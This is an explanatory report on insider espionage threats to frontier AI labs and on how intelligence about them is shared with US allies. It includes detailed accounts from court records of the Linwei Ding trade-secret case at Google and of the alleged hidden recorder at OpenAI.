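# Insider espionage at frontier AI labs, and what allied governments are told

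## What AI labs keep secret, and how spying and intelligence sharing work

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They keep much of what makes their models good secret, and foreign governments have obvious reasons to want it. One way to get it is through an insider, an employee or contractor with authorised access to a lab's buildings, systems or knowledge. An insider who works for a foreign government is a foreign agent, as distinct from an AI agent, which is software that acts on its own.

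Labs and governments respond to this threat largely with secrecy. The secrecy that keeps rivals from learning what a new American model can do may also keep Britain, Canada and other US allies from learning it, even though they have to deal with the model's effects, for instance on their computer networks.

### What a lab has to protect

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divides a lab's technical secrets into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A spy would also want the executives' plans and any dangerous facts the lab has discovered.

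Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, and the cost of producing it at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that stole the file would have the model's abilities at once, without the research team or months of work needed to develop them. It could also modify the model, including by removing the safeguards that make it refuse to help with, say, a cyberattack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, add that a thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that push a legitimate developer towards caution. The file's size gives it some protection, because several terabytes are hard to move unnoticed and a lab can cap how much data leaves its network.

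Algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, have no such protection. Toner notes that one may fit in a single sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, found no strong link between how valuable such a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, whose central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

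According to the same study, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A developer who obtained a full year of a rival's unpublished progress could therefore, in theory, match the rival with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. That matters a good deal to a country like China, which US export controls cut off from some of the best chips. A stolen training method also stays useful longer than stolen weights, because it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while newer models will overtake the stolen one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a thief who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) before its inventors published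 it. The thief would have gained no model to run, but could have made each later model far more useful.

A training recipe is of little use to a government that lacks the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though that government could sell the recipe to one that has them. Some secrets also lose their value within weeks because someone else works out the same thing.

Training data falls somewhere in between. It includes expert-written examples and people's rankings of a model's answers, which are slow and expensive to collect, so stealing them saves time and money. Toner reports that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs.

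A stolen chip design is of limited use to a government without a factory able to make the chip, and Toner points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the great majority of those factories. Much of the material in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose espionage conviction a court later overturned, concerned Google's own AI chips. Designs for computing clusters, which set out how to connect thousands of chips and run them as one machine, are probably more useful, since a government can apply them to chips it already owns.

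Executives' plans include release dates, supply deals, and what a company means to ask of governments or concede to them. A case from outside AI shows how valuable such plans can be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount how, in 2004, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and hid listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Australia then knew the other side's position in talks worth billions of dollars. A government listening to a lab's leadership could similarly use what it heard to time its own chip purchases or to prepare for a model before anyone else knew of it.

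Labs also keep dangerous findings secret. While testing a model, a lab may learn that the model can find unknown software weaknesses or give real help to someone building a weapon. Any government that learns of an unrepaired weakness in widely used software can use it to break in. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which a single leaked hacking capability led to disruption around the world, including in Britain's National Health Service, though North Korea's aims and the state of the health service's computers also played a part. An ally has no pressing need for a lab's training recipe, but it does need to know about a weakness in its own hospitals' software, even though each extra person told is one more who could leak it.

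### How a secret leaves with a person

The most common route is theft for personal gain, in which an employee copies files to start a company or impress the next employer. US law calls this trade-secret theft, which means taking confidential business information for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, whether or not a foreign government is involved. The same act becomes economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body that the government controls. Because the copying can look identical in both cases, prosecutors often have to infer what the thief knew and intended from travel, messages and business plans.

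Much knowledge also leaves labs without being stolen in the usual sense. Researchers change jobs, sometimes across borders, and take what they know with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues remark that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary.

A foreign government can recruit someone who already works at the lab. Some insiders spy for money, like Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow. Others spy because of political beliefs, like Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's intelligence agency who spied for Cuba. Resentment of an employer can also be a motive, as can a romance that an intelligence service has arranged. Some people reveal secrets without ever learning that they are sources, for example when someone at a conference dinner steers a friendly technical conversation towards what they want to know. Intelligence officers call this elicitation.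 AI researchers are easy targets for it because their field has a habit of open discussion and the line between publishable and protected details is blurry.

Instead of recruiting an existing employee, a government can train someone, help them become a strong candidate and wait for the lab to hire them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this costly but highly effective. Remote work allows a cheaper version, in which the applicant lies about who or where they are. Gekker and colleagues list such deceptive hiring among the ways states seek access. The new hire need not be senior. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering its code. Although the accusation was of sabotage rather than spying, it suggests how much a junior insider may be able to reach.

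The remaining route is pressure, in which a foreign service may threaten an employee with exposure, legal trouble or violence, or threaten relatives who live within its reach. It can also create the grounds for a threat by having an officer ask for a small, apparently harmless favour, then tell the employee that the favour was a crime and demand something in return for silence. Pressure is hard to screen for because an ordinary background check looks for a criminal record or a false CV, and a coerced employee may have neither. Pressure can also turn commercial theft into espionage, since a foreign service can threaten to expose an employee who stole files to found a start-up.

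### Hacking and copying from outside

An outside hacker has to break through a company's defences, whereas an insider already has a valid login and knows where things are. Both can steal the same material. According to Toner, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner does not say who was responsible. An employee could have passed on the same algorithmic secrets in conversation. The two methods can also be combined, as when a hacker gets in with a bribed employee's password.

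A developer can copy a model by querying it, without an insider or a break-in. In this technique, called distillation, the developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors who do it against a lab's terms of service. In figures that Toner cites, Anthropic attributed over 16 million such exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

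In April 2026, a White House memo accused mainly China-based actors of using disguised accounts to extract American models' capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, issued a joint warning with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six Chinese companies and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

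Distillation is different from stealing a model, though headlines often confuse the two. Toner insists that it cannot deliver a whole model. It produces training data, which lets the copier speed up or skip some stages of development. Public information does not settle how much that has helped Chinese companies. Distillation, even on a huge scale, is therefore not evidence that anyone has placed a spy inside a lab.

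### Catching spies and telling allies

Counterintelligence means preventing, detecting and investigating spying by foreign governments. The FBI leads it in the United States and MI5 in Britain. A lab can vet applicants, monitor its own network and practise compartmentalisation, which means limiting each secret to the people who need it for their work. But it cannot see what a foreign intelligence service is planning. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. Governments hesitate to share this intelligence because doing so might expose how they got it, and companies hesitate to report incidents because the reports might help a competitor. An agency may therefore suspect an employee whom the lab trusts, without having seen the lab access logs that would show whether the suspicion was right.

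The closest intelligence-sharing arrangement between governments is Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 US-UK agreement on intercepted communications, and the other three countries joined over the following decade. The members exchange what their own agencies collect, but a lab's test results belong to the company, so membership does not by itself entitle the Australian or Canadian government to see them.

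Secrets shared with an ally usually come with conditions. Under originator control, the recipient may pass a secret on only with the consent of the government that supplied it. For example, if the United States told Britain about a software weakness that an American model had found, Britain could not warn Canada, or perhaps even a British company running the affected software, until Washington agreed. This rule makes governments more willing to share secrets because they keep control over who receives them, but it can also prevent a warning from going beyond the first recipient.

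Two government bodies deal with the labs directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Their main tool is pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before customers can use it. Both began this work through voluntary agreements with companies. Neither is a counterintelligence service, but a body like AISI may be the only way an allied government's own officials learn first-hand what an unreleased American model can do.

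In principle, sharing information about frontier AI with allies need not help spies much. Toner lists what outsiders most need to know, including the results of safety tests, the goals that developers train into their models, and how far AI has taken over AI research itself. She notes that this list hardly overlaps with the trade secrets a thief would want. Toner was writing about Congress and the American public, but the argument applies reasonably well to allies. It is weakest when a test finds something dangerous, because the result is itself the secret.

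### Why the evidence is thin

Known cases undercount spying because successful spying stays hidden. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not find until 1952. A count of known cases in 1951 would have missed it. Court records also undercount spying, because they include only people who were caught and publicly prosecuted.

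People who know about thefts have mixed motives for discussing them. A company that admits that its secrets were stolen may lose customers and invite lawsuits, but a company that wants tougher rules against foreign competitors, or an excuse for their catching up, gains from making theft look widespread. Intelligence agencies keep quiet to protect their sources, but speak up when they want funding or a particular policy. Security specialists can also benefit from warnings about theft. Several people who worked on *AI Security Priorities* are employed by Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, and the paper states that Irregular could profit if others adopt its recommendations. These motives don't make the warnings false, but they are a reason to check what evidence supports each one besides the speaker's authority.

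Witnesses before Congress in April 2026 differed in how much they emphasized theft. Mahmood told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese companies and "state-backed operatives" were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI. Toner acknowledged to senators that theft happens, but said that Chinese researchers are also innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that theft fully explains China's progress. The public evidence that some theft occurs is much stronger than the evidence for how much of that progress it explains.

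Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to be true in December 2026. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab might not notice a theft, and a lab that did notice might not disclose it. The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence against frequent, clumsy theft, but very weak evidence against a single theft by a careful intelligence service. Bengio and colleagues do record other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

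## Court records: the Google engineer whose espionage conviction was overturned

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while preparing to run a start-up in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Seven months later the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions but acquitted Ding of espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. Both sides have appealed.

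### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where thousands of chips work together to train AI models. His task was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that many AI developers use, run efficiently. The job also gave him legitimate access to confidential designs for much of the rest of the system. These details are allegations from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which set out the final charges. The trial jury later convicted Ding on every count but did not necessarily accept every detail.

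From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding copied the contents of internal documents into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored some transfers out of its network, but a new PDF presumably attracted less attention than an original design document would have.

Published totals for the theft vary because they count different things. Prosecutors said Ding transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The case focused on 105 of those documents, which the government said contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' earlier *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty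 of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably refers to these 105 documents.

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories, which covered the inner workings of Google's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU); the design of whole systems of TPUs and GPUs; the software that makes thousands of chips act as one computer; and a custom network card that moves data between machines. Google hoped some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). None of the categories included model weights or a recipe for training a model. The plans for connecting and managing GPUs were probably the most useful part for a Chinese start-up without a chip factory.

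### Two companies and a talent programme

On 13 June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company developing software to speed up machine learning. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu.

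Ding was also starting his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He had founded it by 30 May 2023, when he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. MiraclePlus accepted Zhisuan, and in November an affiliate of the programme invested in return for a 7% stake. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In November he also sent colleagues a Zhisuan document that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

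Most of the evidence about the Chinese government dates from the same few weeks. A presentation that Ding circulated on 17 November 2023 cited national policies encouraging AI, including a 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that rewards people for bringing knowledge from abroad. He wrote that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal memo of 14 December set out Zhisuan's intention to sell to government agencies and universities. At trial, prosecutors also presented evidence that Ding planned to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips.

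### How Google noticed

Google already had many of the usual defences. It logged file transfers, limited the relevant secrets to employees whose work related to them, and automatically restricted network access for staff travelling to China. It also had an alarm for impossible combinations of locations, such as an employee's badge opening a door in California while their account logged in from Beijing.

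Ding first drew attention with another upload, which he made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. When a Google investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the thousand or more files he had uploaded earlier.

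Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at a MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this.

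FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. He was arrested on 6 March, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Google therefore took about 19 months to discover the main theft. It evidently had the records it needed, since it found the uploads when it searched Ding's history, but it had not connected them with a theft. On 8 December it also accepted his signed promise that he had no copies left. The Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after he made that promise. A full search of his upload history on 8 December might have led Google to the personal account before the download.

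Ding was also fairly careless. He uploaded files from China and promoted his company at a public event under his own name. Someone who avoided both mistakes might have been noticed later, or not at all. We can't infer from one case how often that happens, but this one shows that a person with ordinary technical skills could copy thousands of pages from a company that took security seriously.

### The two offences

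Ding first faced four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 the grand jury replaced them with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Section 1832 of title 18 of the US Code covers trade-secret theft, and section 1831 covers economic espionage. Both offences require much of the same proof.

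| What prosecutors must prove | Theft (1832) | Espionage (1831) | Main evidence against Ding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information was a trade secret | Yes | Yes | 105 design documents, and Google's efforts to protect them |
| The defendant knowingly took, copied or possessed it without permission | Yes | Yes | Copying through Notes, and uploads to a personal account |
| It related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Yes | No | Google used the technology in its own products and rented it to cloud customers |
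| The defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically | Yes | No | The Rongshu job offer, and Ding's plans for Zhisuan |
| The defendant knew or intended that the owner would suffer harm | Yes | No | Ding's plan to replicate Google's platform for a rival business |
| The defendant intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body or person acting for it, would benefit | No | Yes | The talent-programme application, policy presentation and plans for state customers |
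| Maximum penalty for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million | |

Under section 1831, the beneficiary can be a "foreign instrumentality" as well as a government. The law defines an instrumentality as an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned chip company would normally qualify, but a private start-up that merely hopes for a government contract would not.

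Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts before trial. Chhabria refused in 2025. He held that the foreign government does not have to sponsor or coordinate the theft, and that the thief does not have to hand anything over, Courthouse News reported. But in the same ruling he called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360. At a hearing that April, he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

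### The trial and the verdict

At trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that he had followed a common path in Silicon Valley by planning his own company while still working for a large one. They described the copied material as personal notes to help him remember his work. In closing, one of them told jurors that being a bad employee "is not a crime". The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone.

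On 29 January, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. It had deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). A senior FBI official called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Many articles from the following months repeat that description, but it has been out of date since the espionage conviction was overturned in August.

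### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial on every count. An American judge can acquit a defendant after a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even when the evidence is read in the way most favourable to the prosecution.

The theft counts easily met this test. In a 29 June order, Chhabria wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had made the uploads to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

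The espionage counts required proof of Ding's intent at the time of each theft, and the indictment dated every count between June 2022 and April 2023. But the evidence of his interest in the Chinese government came from September to December 2023. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's purpose in spring 2023 from his dealings with state bodies that November. Prosecutor Casey Boome replied that Ding had planned all along to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government, and that a reasonable jury could trace the plan back to May 2022.

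Prosecutors also argued that Ding committed part of the same crime in December 2023, when he was clearly interested in state support and downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria did not see how someone could steal the same files again by moving them from one place to another. He also said prosecutors had never told the jury the December download was a theft. One of Ding's lawyers, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

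Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts on 20 August. He wrote that there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the government. At most, by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). According to Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026), Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime.

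He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), say in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that Ding's ineptitude helped weaken the proof of intent. That makes some sense, because the more Ding seems to have improvised, the harder it is to believe that he was following a plan from 2022 to serve the Chinese state.

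### Was the jury or the judge right?

There is a reasonable case for the jury's verdict. Few thieves write down their purpose beforehand, so jurors often have to infer it from what happens later. Ding took plans for large AI computing clusters, and many of the likely customers for such clusters in China are public bodies or state-owned companies. The Chinese government had been calling for this kind of infrastructure since 2017, and Ding was courting state customers within months of founding Zhisuan. A juror could conclude that he had planned to do so from the start.

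The jury also did not need to find that Ding cared about China's success. Under section 1831, it would be enough that he knew the Chinese government would benefit, even if he only wanted money. Robert Hanssen also spied for money. So Chhabria's remark about making money off the Chinese government does not settle the matter on its own.

But a simpler explanation, that Ding wanted to profit personally, fits the early evidence at least as well. When the uploads began, he was about to receive a well-paid offer from a start-up, and he later decided to found his own. He could have done both without any thought of the Chinese state. Founders in China have good reason to mention national policy when they seek funding, much as American founders mention defence when they want Pentagon contracts. If such a pitch were enough to prove economic espionage, almost anyone who stole secrets for a Chinese AI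 company would be guilty of it, and little would distinguish it from trade secret theft.

The judge seems to have the better argument on the charges as prosecutors brought them, mainly because of the dates. The case might have been closer if they had built it around late 2023, when Ding was applying to the talent programme and still had the files. Section 1831 covers knowingly possessing stolen secrets as well as taking them. Prosecutors would still have had to show that he meant to use those particular secrets in a way that would benefit the state, but they would not have needed to guess what he was thinking 18 months earlier.

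### Proving a government's role

China's government influences private companies through national plans, funding, talent programmes and its own purchases. A founder can respond to all of these without taking instructions from an official. Economic espionage is therefore hard to prove, because a prosecutor has to distinguish a thief who wanted to serve the state from one who saw it as a good customer. It is also easy to allege, because almost any ambitious Chinese technology company has some connection to government policy.

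At about the same time, in the summer of 2026, the Department of Justice dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against a group of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial. Prosecutors had accused the companies of stealing DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. Prosecutors drop old cases for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that state involvement is generally hard to prove.

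The Ding case is limited evidence of how much AI technology the Chinese government has stolen. Neither the original conviction nor the acquittal established whether the government received any of Google's secrets, because section 1831 does not require proof that it did. The court had to decide what Ding intended or knew. There is strong evidence that he meant to build a business from the secrets, but no public evidence that a Chinese official asked him to take them.

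### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term is far below the ten-year maximum for a single count of trade-secret theft. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one such count, according to the Department of Justice. His longer sentence is not surprising, because the files included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches.

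The Department of Justice is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). American prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal, but they can here because the jury had already found Ding guilty, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Neither appeal had a reported decision by early December 2026, so the espionage convictions could still be restored and the theft convictions could still be overturned.

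On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five companies linked to Ding: Zhisuan, the firm behind MiraclePlus, and three related investment entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists all five. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets since 5 January 2023, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

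*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, describes the sanctions on the investment entities. The sanctions freeze any property the entities have within US jurisdiction and ban transactions with them, except for importing goods. Americans also may not buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt. The government first used this law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

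China's commerce ministry objected the next day, promised unspecified "necessary measures" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions do not contradict Chhabria's ruling, because the sanctions law targets significant theft of American trade secrets whether or not a foreign government was behind it, and the State Department did not have to convince a jury. Neither Zhisuan nor MiraclePlus was a defendant in the criminal case, so no court has decided whether MiraclePlus knew the technology it was funding came from stolen files.

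## Court records: the recorder at OpenAI and other technology insiders

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a room where the company's leaders held confidential meetings. They have charged him with one offence, intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. Officials describe the case as a national security matter, but as of early December prosecutors had not charged him with espionage, trade-secret theft or working for Saudi Arabia.

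### The device behind the television

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 after five years at Meta. His online profiles described him as an engineering lead on OpenAI's platform for AI agents, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). He had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to become a citizen.

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI team that looks for listening devices swept an executive conference room and found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product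 plans and the company's dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room. A recorder there could have captured algorithmic secrets and executives' plans, but not model weights.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and its origin, and had identified the employee who planted it. The company did not explain what the models did, so it is hard to judge how much they helped. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times in September. Prosecutors say he had also used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where executives met.

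They also say that in late September he used his wife's account with an unnamed chatbot to ask how to build a recorder. The questions covered how to start recording when someone speaks, listen live through a web browser and encrypt the memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said its design helped it evade detection. The device in the FBI's photographs carries the brand of Seeed Studio, which sells cheap electronics to hobbyists. OpenAI's description could still be right, since a cheap circuit board can run strong encryption. But the brand and the alleged chatbot questions suggest that an engineer assembled the device at home rather than getting it from an intelligence service. This is mild evidence against a professional operation, though a foreign government might also prefer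 its sources to buy their own parts.

### From discovery to arrest

OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and added a camera to the room. Prosecutors say the camera filmed Alfozan entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. Some reports, including Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), mistakenly say this footage shows him planting the recorder. He allegedly left a bag in a different room the same day. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and another, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

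Forlini describes Alfozan's return to the room as a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI told her that between the discovery and the arrest it had put him on leave, taken his work equipment, suspended his network access and restricted where he could go in the office. It is unclear which of these steps came before 5 October. OpenAI also said it had worked with the FBI on the timing of his dismissal to avoid disrupting the investigation. The new camera suggests someone thought the culprit might come back, so leaving the room accessible may have been deliberate.

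The FBI arrested Alfozan four days later, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

OpenAI seems to have found this recorder within about two days, whereas Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's main theft. But in November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A device installed around 28 September cannot account for recordings from earlier in the month. If prosecutors are right about the dates, someone was recording meetings for weeks before OpenAI noticed.

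### A wiretapping charge

Using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that Alfozan deliberately recorded, or tried to record, people who could reasonably expect privacy. They do not have to show that anyone in the room revealed a trade secret, or who would have gained from it. They therefore avoid the problem of proving intent that caused the espionage counts against Ding to fail.

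The complaint did not allege spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) points out, and it did not explain what Alfozan wanted the recordings for. Senior officials went further when they announced the arrest. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

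Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

### The argument over Saudi Arabia

Nearly everything publicly known about Alfozan's Saudi connections comes from arguments over bail. Those arguments are about whether he would flee, and a person can have strong reasons to leave the country without being a spy.

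Prosecutors said in October that Alfozan had been in frequent contact on WhatsApp with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026, the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). He had said he would not leave OpenAI until he had full rights to his company shares, according to Ortutay and Marcelo's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

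He also had one-way tickets to fly to Saudi Arabia with his wife and baby son on 12 October, three days after the arrest. They left without him on 10 October, on new tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had booked and paid for.

Alfozan's lawyers offered innocent explanations for the travel. They said he had bought the original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the family planned to spend his roughly two-month paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They said the military official was his wife's brother-in-law, and that his wife had left because of a visa problem and intended to return. The argument about when he bought the tickets would be weaker if the recordings did start earlier in September.

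At a hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan to stay in jail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bail, and Tse asked whether it would do so even at $10 million. He said the offer looked like "a blank check". Bail is usually meant to deter defendants from fleeing by making them lose money if they do, which does not work if a government will pay.

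The consulate's offer is much better evidence of a flight risk than of espionage. Saudi consulates have paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes. In Portland, Oregon, the consulate provided bail money for a Saudi student awaiting trial over a fatal traffic collision. In 2017 he cut off his ankle monitor and escaped to Saudi Arabia.

In a November motion, the defence asked Tse to reconsider and said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was over, and that many of the discussions in the audio files might contain trade secrets. They also alleged that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi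 government*).

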